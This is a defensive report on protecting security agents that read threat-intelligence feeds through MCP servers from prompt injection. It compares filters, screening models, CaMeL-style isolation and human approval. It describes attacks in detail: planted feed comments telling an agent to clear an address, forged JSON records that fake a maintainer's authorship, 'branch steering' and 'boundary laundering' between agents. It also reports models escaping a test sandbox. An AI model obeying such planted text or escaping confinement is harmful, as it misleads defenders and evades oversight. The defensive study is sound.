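JSON uses quotation marks to show where a value starts and ends. If a comment contains a quotation mark, the server's code puts a backslash in front of it so that a program reading the record treats it as an ordinary character. This is called escaping, and standard JSON software does it automatically. Escaping reliably prevents a comment from breaking the record for programs, because they follow the rules of JSON exactly. The next experiments show that a language model does not follow those rules exactly.

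Length limits are the simplest filter. They stop an attacker from filling the context with junk, and they leave no room for a sentence in an address field. They are much less effective on comments, because a misleading comment can be short. "University research scanner, safe to ignore" has 43 characters, so it would survive any limit that left comments useful. A server should also apply the limit to each comment separately. If it joins all the comments and then cuts the result, one very long comment could push out the genuine ones.

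A phrase filter searches for wording typical of attacks, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, and replaces or removes it. The filter is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but attackers can evade it by rewording the command or using another language.

Some developers have a model rewrite the text instead. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, tests a rewriter that must produce "neutral, factual information only" while leaving code, file paths and numbers unchanged. The rewriter should turn a command into a description. *PARSE* (2026) objects that rewriting also changes legitimate language that carries authority. An analyst reading an advisory needs to know whether the vendor wrote "patch immediately" or "consider patching". A rewriter would also leave a false claim intact, and might make it sound more credible by removing odd phrasing that hinted it was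 false.

### Why a label can't bind the model

A label changes the text the model reads without restricting the actions it can take. Like the markers that hosts already put around tool results, it "relies on the agent respecting the policy", in the words of *No More, No Less*. The coding agents in the Sentry attack had such a policy and still ran the attacker's code.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses mathematical proof to examine which agent designs are secure whatever the model does. Dongol assumes that the attacker chooses which parts of the input the model treats as instructions. Under that assumption, wrapping can't guarantee security, because any marking that leaves the comment readable also leaves the instruction in it readable. Withholding a permission does guarantee that the agent can't take the action concerned. For example, an agent with no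 tool for closing alerts can't close one, whatever it has read.

Unlike a worst-case model, real models usually follow the policy, but it is hard to know how often they will when someone is trying to defeat it. Dongol points out that tests on known attacks can't show that no attack succeeds, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers bypassed twelve recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including spotlighting, by adapting to them.

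### Forged records that the model takes for real ones

Labels also fail if the attacker can forge them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that do this. In agent data injection, the model mistakes an outsider's text for information the system itself supplied, such as an author's name or the result of an earlier tool call, rather than for an instruction, as in ordinary injection. The agent carries on with the user's task but uses the attacker's data.

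In one demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent to apply a fix only if it came from a project maintainer. The attacker posted a comment that imitated the end of its own record and the start of a new one, naming a maintainer as the author. The tool that fetched the comments recorded the real author correctly, but Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all misread the record and ran the attacker's command after asking the user for approval. The explanation they displayed repeated the false attribution, so a careful user would probably have approved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

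The researchers also asked six models from late 2025 simple questions about structured records, such as who wrote the first comment. When the records were in JSON, forged data changed the answer in 31% to 43% of cases. Escaping didn't prevent this, because the models often treated escaped quotation marks as real ones. Forged punctuation could work even when it was the wrong kind. Models seem to recognise the structure of a record by its general look, so text that resembles a new record can pass for one.

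Training against ordinary injections gave almost no protection. With no added defence, an agent running on GPT-5.2 fell for 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections but 49.1% of 108 forged-data attacks. Choi and colleagues then tried several defences:

- A screening model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, caught none of the 108 attacks, although it caught about a third of the ordinary injections.
- A second model compared the agent's actions with the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through, because the actions did match the request. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of them.
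- Random characters added to every field name cut the success rate to 28.7%, and the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% before.

With random field names, "trust" in the wrapped report might become "trust_k7m2xq", and the operator would instruct the model to believe only fields with that ending. On the simple questions about JSON records, this cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. The agent did worse because some attacks added a false entry to a list, such as a transaction, and the model included it in a total without checking the field names.

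Stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outsiders' text also stopped nearly all the attacks on JSON records. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the filter damaged web addresses and file paths. It would be a poor fit for threat intelligence, where web addresses are often the reason for reading the record.

Nobody seems to have tested these attacks on threat-intelligence feeds, but the conditions for them exist. A comment on 192.0.2.102 could imitate a second record, supposedly from a government source, that clears the address. The attacker would have to know the format of the records, which is easy to find out if the server is open source. Random field names should help the model look up who made a claim, but they may not help it count how many sources agree, so the server's code should do the counting and return the number in a separate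 field.

### Screening with a second model

A screening model reads the tool output before the agent does and decides whether it contains an injection. If the model finds one, the software can withhold the whole result or cut out the passage. The *MetaPI* benchmark describes PromptArmor, a defence in which the screening model quotes the suspicious words and the software deletes them. Another defence in the benchmark runs the agent's own model a second time, with the tool output but without the user's request, and records the tool calls it makes. A call the model makes even without the request probably came from the tool output.

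Gazani and colleagues' test of 20 injected alerts is the most relevant to a security team because it compared fixed rules with a screening language model on security alerts. The rules masked or cut known attack phrases, encoded text and overlong text. The screening model checked each alert for attempts to override the agent's instructions, change its role, extract its prompt or force an action. The agent made its decisions using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that ran on the researchers' own machine.

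Of the 20 alerts, eight contained commands to override the agent's instructions, six were attempts to misuse its tools, three assigned it a new persona and three were requests to leak data. The rules stopped three of the 20 and the screen stopped 18. Of the two that got past the screen, one was an attempt to misuse a tool and the other was an override that jailbroke the model. The rules' and screen's counts total 21, so the researchers must have run the screen on some alerts that the rules had also caught.

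The difference between 3 and 18 is too large to be chance, but neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38% for the rules and from 68% to 99% for the screen. These ranges assume that the 20 alerts are a fair sample of what attackers would write, but the researchers wrote them, and no attacker got to see a refusal and try again. The rules did stop the attack in a separate trial, where an overlong username contained a stock override phrase, which is the sort of text they look for.

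The screen is also open to attack, because the model has to read the hostile text to judge it, and the text may influence the judgement. Gazani and colleagues describe the screen as the agent's model checking its own input, so wording that fools the model during screening may well fool it again when it acts on the alert. They also check that the agent's answer names one of four permitted actions: block an address, delete a file, end a process or do nothing. This should stop the agent from running an arbitrary command, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who wants the alert ignored, since "do nothing" is a permitted answer.

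The researchers propose adding the wording of the two missed attacks to the screen's examples so that it catches them. That would improve the score on these 20 alerts but might do little to catch attacks in new ones.

### False alarms when the text quotes an attack

The researchers report no results for harmless alerts, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. A screen that blocked everything would have scored 20 out of 20.

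False alarms matter because injections are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 records in a month and ten contain an injection. A screen that catches 90% of injections will find nine. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and about one flagged record in twelve will contain an injection. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, that falls to one in 112.

Security text probably raises the rate, since reports such as Check Point Research's article on Skynet quote the attacks they describe. Gazani and colleagues tell their screening model not to block examples or discussions of prompt injection. This is sensible, but an attacker can disguise a live instruction as an example.

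Some screens also perform badly outside English. *AgentShield* reports that two off-the-shelf classifiers raised false alarms on almost all Kurdish and Arabic text. A team that tracks attackers in the Middle East could lose most of its local sources to such false alarms. The detector in the table above cut Qwen3-32B's completion of ordinary tasks from 83.5% to 37.1%, which few teams would accept.

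The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it silently drops a flagged record, it may discard evidence. The criminal who controls 192.0.2.102 could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to the address's record, so that the filter hides the record from the agent. A safer filter would remove only the flagged comment, keep the address and the number of reports, and tell the analyst what it had done. Gazani and colleagues' prototype does part of this by sending a high-severity alert to the team's dashboard whenever it blocks something. An analyst who sees that the blocked text is a research article quoting an attack can then release it.

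### Wrapping in the server, a gateway or the client

A developer can wrap text at the tool server, at a gateway or at the client, which is the part of the host that connects to servers. Different information is available at each of these points.

| Place | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Can see which feed, account and field each piece of text came from | Doesn't control the operator's instructions |
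| Gateway | Can treat the results of every server in the same way | Can't recover authors' names that the server has dropped |
| Client | Controls both the final text and the operator's instructions | Depends on the server for details of the authors |

Only the server can reliably label a comment as the work of an unreviewed member, but the label does little unless the host tells the model how to treat it. The client can also choose a new random marker for each run and tell the model what it is. It is therefore probably best for the server to keep the fields separate and for the client to add the markers. A team that doesn't trust a server should have the client treat everything from that server as untrusted, including its labels.

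A gateway appeals to large organisations because one team can manage it for everyone. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft design, includes scanning of servers' responses. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, a developer article, recommends gateways for checking identities, enforcing permissions and keeping records, but warns against expecting them to detect abuse that lies in the meaning of the text. That warning fits the evidence on filters, since a gateway can run only the same imperfect filters that are available elsewhere. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing.

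Under the July revision of MCP, HTTP requests carry the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the message, according to Model Context Protocol's release announcement. The headers describe only the request, so a gateway that reads nothing else would correctly allow a lookup of 192.0.2.102 without checking the comment the lookup returned.

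### What the MCP specification requires

In the specification of 28 July 2026, a "must" is a rule that every compliant program has to follow, and a "should" is a recommendation. The table lists the duties from the specification's section on tools that affect returned text.

| Who | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Sanitise tool outputs | Must |
| Server | Return structured results in the format it has declared, if it has declared one | Must |
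| Client | Validate results before passing them to the model | Should |
| Client | Check structured results against the declared format | Should |
| Client | Pass on tools' error messages so that the model can correct its calls | Should |
| Gateway | No separate duty to inspect or mark results | None |

The section's only recommendation for proxies that combine several servers is that they distinguish tools with the same name. A gateway that presents itself to the host as an MCP server arguably also takes on the server's duty to sanitise outputs.

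That duty is the strongest in the table and also the vaguest. One developer might escape the quotation marks, another might delete every sentence that looks like a command, and both could claim to comply. The second approach would strip the advice from a feed of advisories. The client's duty to "validate" results is just as open to interpretation, and it is only a recommendation.

A declared format is more useful, because a program can check it exactly. A server could declare that a field holds a whole number from 0 to 100, and a client could then reject a sentence in that field. A comment field has to accept prose, so a comment containing an injection would pass the check.

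Model Context Protocol also has no standard field for a trust label. A server can label content with its intended audience, priority and last modification time, but the standard labels don't cover who wrote the text or how far to trust it. A server can add its own fields for that information, as in the wrapped report above, but a client written by somebody else won't be able to interpret them. Following the recommendation to pass on error messages can also expose the model to a feed provider's text, because download errors can contain it.

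The NSA recommends treating the output of every tool as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a review, and checking it for excessive length, forbidden keywords and signs of injection before anything else uses it. According to MCP's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, the protocol can't enforce its security principles, so a security team has to find out what its own server and host do. For example, it can put a harmless test sentence containing quotation marks and brackets into a record it controls, look up the record, and read exactly what the host sends to the model.

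## Isolating untrusted text from the model that acts

Even if a developer carefully wraps a hostile comment, the model that chooses the agent's actions still reads it. Isolation prevents this by having ordinary code, or a second model without tools, read the comment and pass on only what the acting model needs. Instructions in the comment then can't reach the acting model, though the comment may still lead to a false verdict.

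### Two kinds of sandbox

Security advice often recommends "sandboxing" an agent's tools, which can mean two things. Usually it means confining a running program so that it can open only certain files and make only certain network connections. The NSA recommends doing this to MCP tools with operating system features such as AppContainers on Windows or AppArmor and SELinux on Linux. If an attacker slipped malicious code into one of the example server's libraries, this kind of sandbox could stop the code from reading the analyst's documents or spreading to other machines.

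The confined server would still have to fetch text from feeds and return it. To the operating system, a planted comment on 192.0.2.102 is ordinary data, so it would pass through to the model. If the model then closed the alert, it would use a different tool that has permission to do so, and the sandbox would have nothing to block.

Confinement can also fail. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their test environment and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. The test didn't reflect normal use, because OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards against risky cyber activity, but it is a reason not to rely on one barrier.

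Sandboxing can also mean keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts, which this report calls isolation. A team needs both kinds of sandboxing because neither can replace the other.

### Typed fields

The simplest form of isolation reduces each result to typed fields, whose values code can check against an exact rule. A field might hold a whole number from 0 to 100, a date, or one word from a fixed list. The example server's collection program already does this for IP lists, keeping only digits and dots.

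If a result consists of one of four verdicts, a score from 0 to 100 and a date in the past year, it can take 4 × 101 × 365 values, or about 147,000. An attacker who controlled all three fields could pick any of these, but none of them contains a sentence. This protection holds whichever model the team uses and however persuasive the attacker is, as long as the code checks every field and no text gets in by another route, such as an error message.

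Typed fields suit feeds that already publish numbers. A comment about failed logins is harder to convert because no simple rule can turn prose into a verdict, so a person or a model has to read it.

### A quarantined model

In 2023, Willison proposed having a separate, quarantined model read the untrusted text. This model has no tools, and the privileged model that does have them never reads the text. Software between the two stores the quarantined model's answer as a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents.

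*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The privileged model decides to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result. The quarantined model writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but the quarantined model can't send an email.

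An agent investigating an address often can't choose its next step without the quarantined model's answer. A looser version of the design therefore shows that answer to the acting model after code has checked it against a fixed list of allowed answers. The answer must not be free text, because an injection could cause the quarantined model to copy the injected text into its summary, where the acting model would read it.

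Even the strict version protects only the choice of tools. If an attacker put their own email address in the notes as the colleague's new one, the quarantined model might extract it, and the privileged model would then send an otherwise appropriate email to the attacker.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. It handles a request in five steps:

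1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any tool results yet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter records the sources of every value and who may read it, and carries these records over to any value computed from it.
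5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call.

One policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. In the meeting notes example, a policy could block sending the summary to an address that came from the notes.

For the lookup of 192.0.2.102, the privileged model might write this program:

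```
reports = get_reports("192.0.2.102")
verdict = ask_quarantined_model(reports, ["hostile", "harmless", "unknown"])
if verdict == "harmless":
    close_alert(1047)
else:
    notify_analyst(1047)
```

CaMeL's main guarantee is that a planted comment can't add a line to the program, such as one that emails data to the criminal or changes a firewall rule, even if the comment completely controls the quarantined model. But the comment can still make the quarantined model return the verdict "harmless", and the program will then close the alert, as the criminal intended. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". They don't count it as a breach of the guarantee, since both branches were in the plan from the start.

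*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models agents such as CaMeL in a small formal language and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted. The theorem doesn't protect the verdict in the program above, because that verdict comes from untrusted text. A policy that checked only the input to the tool that closes alerts would also allow the call, because the alert's number came from the analyst.

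CaMeL assumes that the user's request, the operator's instructions and the output of some tools are trustworthy. An analyst who pastes a whole alert into the request breaks that assumption, because the privileged model will read any attacker-written text in the alert while planning. Giving only the alert's number and letting the program fetch the rest is safer.

### Task success and cost

The privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needed the format of each tool's results in advance, so they added the formats to the tool descriptions. A tool server that declares its result formats under MCP already supplies them. Security work faces a harder limitation because investigations change direction. An analyst who finds an odd domain in a record will look it up next, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the model wrote that step into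 it before the investigation began.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off all the policies, so these losses come only from planning ahead and keeping the text separate.

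In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with policies on 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with no injections. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL blocked most of the remaining 26. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but a strict policy would still block some legitimate work. The problem could be worse in threat intelligence than in office tasks, because feeds exist to let a team act on what outsiders have reported.

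Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 injection tests per model on a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for teams of agents. CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of this improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against them 36.1% and 24.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Fable 5 and 0% for GPT-5.5. The tests used only fixed attacks, and the argument for using CaMeL with a strong model is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

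CaMeL is one of several designs of this type. According to *CARI* (2026), FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also label data and enforce rules about where it may go, Progent lets developers program each tool's privileges, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments.

### When one agent instructs another

The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In the clearest demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect three agents: a coordinator, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent messages. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

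The first two agents followed their original plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore planned two messages, one to the colleague and one to the attacker. The system leaked the data even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

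A security team could easily create the same weakness by having one agent investigate an alert and write instructions for another agent that isolates machines. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request in two. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but can't see values that came from tools, which are passed separately as variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains such a value. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

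### Checking the plan before it runs

Each CaMeL policy applies to a single tool call, so rules about the order of events are hard to express. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take, and a model checker searches for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan.

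Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent in a security operations centre. For example, the agent must confirm which machine an alert concerns before isolating it, get human approval before isolating a machine or blocking an address, never block an address that came from untrusted text, and resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They then wrote one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one with the untrusted address. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often real plans are unsafe.

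The rule about untrusted addresses would stop a planted comment from getting the company's mail server blocked. It would also stop an agent from blocking the addresses in a genuine advisory, unless the operator trusted that publisher or a human approved the block.

One of the seven rules addresses suppression, where the agent fails to isolate a machine that it should, by requiring every path through the plan to include isolation. That works for a confirmed attack, but for an ordinary alert nobody knows in advance whether isolation is right. The checker can verify that a plan contains a step, but not that the verdict leading to that step will be true.

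### Answering from each source separately

If one quarantined model reads every feed at once, a single planted comment can affect how it interprets all the other feeds. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method developed for web search that avoids this. It has a model answer the question from each page separately, then combines the answers.

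When the possible answers form a fixed list, the software counts votes. If an attacker controls k′ of the pages and the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes among the honest pages, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the malicious pages contain. For example, if five honest sources label an address hostile and two label it harmless, one malicious source can raise the "harmless" count only to three, which is still less than five.

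Free-form answers need another method, because two correct answers may use different words. The software extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions of each kind with ten pages, one of them malicious. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They used keywords for the short answers.

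| Type of answer | Correct without an attack, ordinary method | Correct without an attack, RobustRAG | Guaranteed correct with one malicious page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short free-form answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |

The guarantee covered about twice as many questions when the answers came from a fixed list, which is a good reason to have a quarantined model choose a verdict instead of writing one. In actual attacks on the free-form version, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of injections from 97% to 12% and of planted falsehoods from 76% to 11%. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the ordinary method, well below tenfold because each call reads only one page.

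RobustRAG works only if useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones, and for a new domain or address they often don't. Nine feeds may have no information about it while the tenth contains the attacker's comment. RobustRAG leaves out "I don't know" answers, so only the answer based on the attacker's comment would remain. A security team could require at least two or three independent publishers to support a claim that a domain or address is safe before accepting it.

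Reading sources separately also makes it harder to connect them. One feed may link an address to a domain and another may link the domain to a piece of malware, so connecting the address to the malware requires both records. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require combining records in this way to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

### The address lookup, reworked

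These designs can be combined in a lookup where the acting model sees only a verdict, a score and a date. For 192.0.2.102, it would work like this:

1. The monitoring system gives the agent the alert's number, its severity and the address, which code has checked.
2. The acting model calls the lookup tool.
3. The server's code queries the sources that publish numbers and calculates the score.
4. A quarantined model reads each source of prose in a separate call and answers "hostile", "harmless" or "unknown". Code changes any other answer to "unknown".
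5. Code counts one vote per source. If the sources disagree, the verdict is "mixed".

The acting model then receives a result such as this:

```
{
  "verdict": "mixed",
  "score": 62,
  "last_report": "2026-11-28"
}
```

The table compares what could happen with four kinds of planted comment.

| Planted comment | Acting model reads the comment | Acting model reads only the three fields |
|---|---|---|
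| An order to use another tool | The agent may use it | The order never reaches the agent |
| Text that imitates a government record | The agent may believe the government cleared the address | The verdict may be wrong, but the agent sees no false author |
| An order to call the address harmless | The agent may close the alert | The verdict may be wrong |
| A false claim that the address is a research scanner | The agent may close the alert | The verdict may be wrong |

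The protection covers only text that arrives through this lookup. If the acting model also reads raw logs, emails or file names, an attacker can put instructions in those instead, so the team has to isolate them in the same way.

The analyst loses the explanation. The agent could have used an honest comment about 40 failed SSH logins between 02:10 and 02:25 to search the company's own logs for the same pattern, but it can't do that with only the word "hostile". The developer can restore some of this detail with more typed fields, such as the number of attempts, the start time, or the ATT&CK technique number. Advisories and news reports are harder to reduce to fields without losing most of their value.

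The analyst could still read the original comment in a separate window that the acting model can't see. A model without tools could also summarise long reports for the analyst. The comment or the summary might mislead the analyst, but neither could give the acting model instructions for using its tools unless the analyst copied it into the conversation.

### Why a false verdict still passes

To be of much use to the analyst, the fixed list of answers has to include the one the attacker wants, such as "harmless". Code can check that "harmless" is on the list, but not that the address is harmless. The acting model receives the same word whether the quarantined model followed an injected instruction or relied on false information.

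The model in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment had a job similar to a quarantined model's. When it had to choose from fixed answers, false claims of authority still misled it a third of the time. A better model should make fewer such mistakes, but isolation itself does not reduce them.

The text also doesn't need to look like an attack. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) describes injections that contain no command but state the attacker's conclusion in specialist language. In its example, a financial document includes a fake analyst comment saying that several models now agree on selling. The false claim about a research scanner would play the same role in a threat-intelligence feed.

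Code can enforce the rule that an unsupported reassurance never closes an alert. If the quarantined model isn't allowed to answer "harmless" about text from outsiders, a planted comment can raise suspicion or have no effect, but it can't clear an address. Only a source that outsiders can't write to, such as the company's own list of approved scanners, could clear it. The agent also must not close an alert just because the verdict is "unknown".

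This rule has two drawbacks. Honest reports of false alarms no longer save the analysts any work, and an attacker can still make an innocent address look hostile. The second drawback matters most when an agent can block addresses by itself.

### Rearranging an aggregating server

In guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that poorly designed AI systems can open new ways to attack an organisation if they have excessive access, rely on untrusted inputs, or automate actions without adequate safeguards. A server that pools many feeds can contribute to all three problems, and its operator can change most of that without dropping any feeds.

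The most useful change is to split the server in two. One server would handle the address lists and numeric scores and return only typed fields to the acting model. The other would handle comments, descriptions and news, and only the quarantined model could call it. URLs can contain words, so the acting model could refer to each one by a number, and code could look up the full URL when a firewall needs it.

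*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a similar division of duties into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. It doesn't specify what a Reader may pass to an Actuator. As boundary laundering shows, the division gives little protection if the Reader passes on prose.

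The server should store each value with its source, the account that supplied it and the time. CaMeLoT gives a combined value the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. By that rule, a single threat level based on both a government list and an anonymous comment is no more trustworthy than the comment. The server should therefore keep the score and the verdict separate. Code, not the agent, should write the log. The six-agency guidance similarly recommends keeping agents away from systems that would let them write to logs. The NSA suggests recording the exact inputs of every call and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result.

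The team should split access keys in the same way, so that the program that queries Shodan can't read the key for AbuseIPDB. It should also use lookup-only keys where a service offers them. The guidance also recommends credentials that expire when a job ends. These work well for actions such as isolating a machine, but many feeds issue only long-lasting keys.

Neither server needs a tool that publishes reports, sends messages or posts to outside services. Leaving them out removes one part of the lethal trifecta. An update could add them back, because a trusted MCP server can often change its capabilities without new approval, according to the NSA. The six agencies recommend a list of permitted tools and versions, which prevents this if the host or gateway enforces it.

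Outgoing connections need a similar list. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that allows only specific web addresses and access methods. The rule for AbuseIPDB should allow only lookups, because a program that can also submit reports could put stolen data in them. The quarantined model's program needs to connect only to that model. For higher-risk agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends blocking network connections by default where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

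The NSA advises grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, which is a reason to move restricted intelligence to a separate server if the server also handles public feeds.

### What a human should approve

None of these changes makes the verdict reliable, so the agent's permissions should reflect how much harm a wrong verdict could do. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Isolating machines or dismissing serious alerts would be hard to fit into that category. The Australian agency was more encouraging in July, describing agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but it still called for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions.

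Containment should require approval, because cutting off the wrong machine can stop a business from working. Dismissing a severe alert should too, even though it changes nothing on the network. The guidance's examples of actions that need a checkpoint include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, but not dismissals. Its test is whether an error would do serious harm, and an attack that nobody investigates can do more harm than an unnecessary reset.

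The guidance also states that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Severity should therefore come from the monitoring system and the importance of the machine. If a feed or the agent could lower the severity, a planted comment might remove both the alert and the need for approval.

If an agent asks for approval too often, analysts will stop using it or approve without looking. Suppose it handles 1,000 alerts a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking every decision would take 50 hours a day, while checking only, say, 20 that involve containment or a severe alert would take one hour. An attacker could still target the other 980, which is a reason to check a random sample of them.

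Approving even 20 requests a day can become a habit if almost all are correct. If one in 200 were wrong, the analysts would see a mistake about every ten days. The team could mix in test cases with known answers to check whether the analysts still notice mistakes.

Approvers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the agent added a true detail to a false diagnosis, which made the diagnosis more convincing. Code should therefore build the approval screen from the original alert, the score and the names of the sources, and clearly mark any comment from an outsider.

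The six agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a human when the stakes are high. This could reduce the number of requests for human approval, but agents that use the same model and read the same false report are likely to make the same mistake. A second agent is more useful if it checks different evidence, such as the company's own network logs.

Temporary actions can also reduce the load. An agent could block an outside address for an hour without approval, provided the address isn't on a list of essential services, and a human could then decide whether to extend the block. Under the July advice, people should be able to review and, where necessary, reverse what an agent has done. A short block is easy to reverse. Reopening a dismissed alert is just as easy technically, but somebody first has to suspect that the dismissal was wrong, and by then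 the attacker may have had days inside the network.
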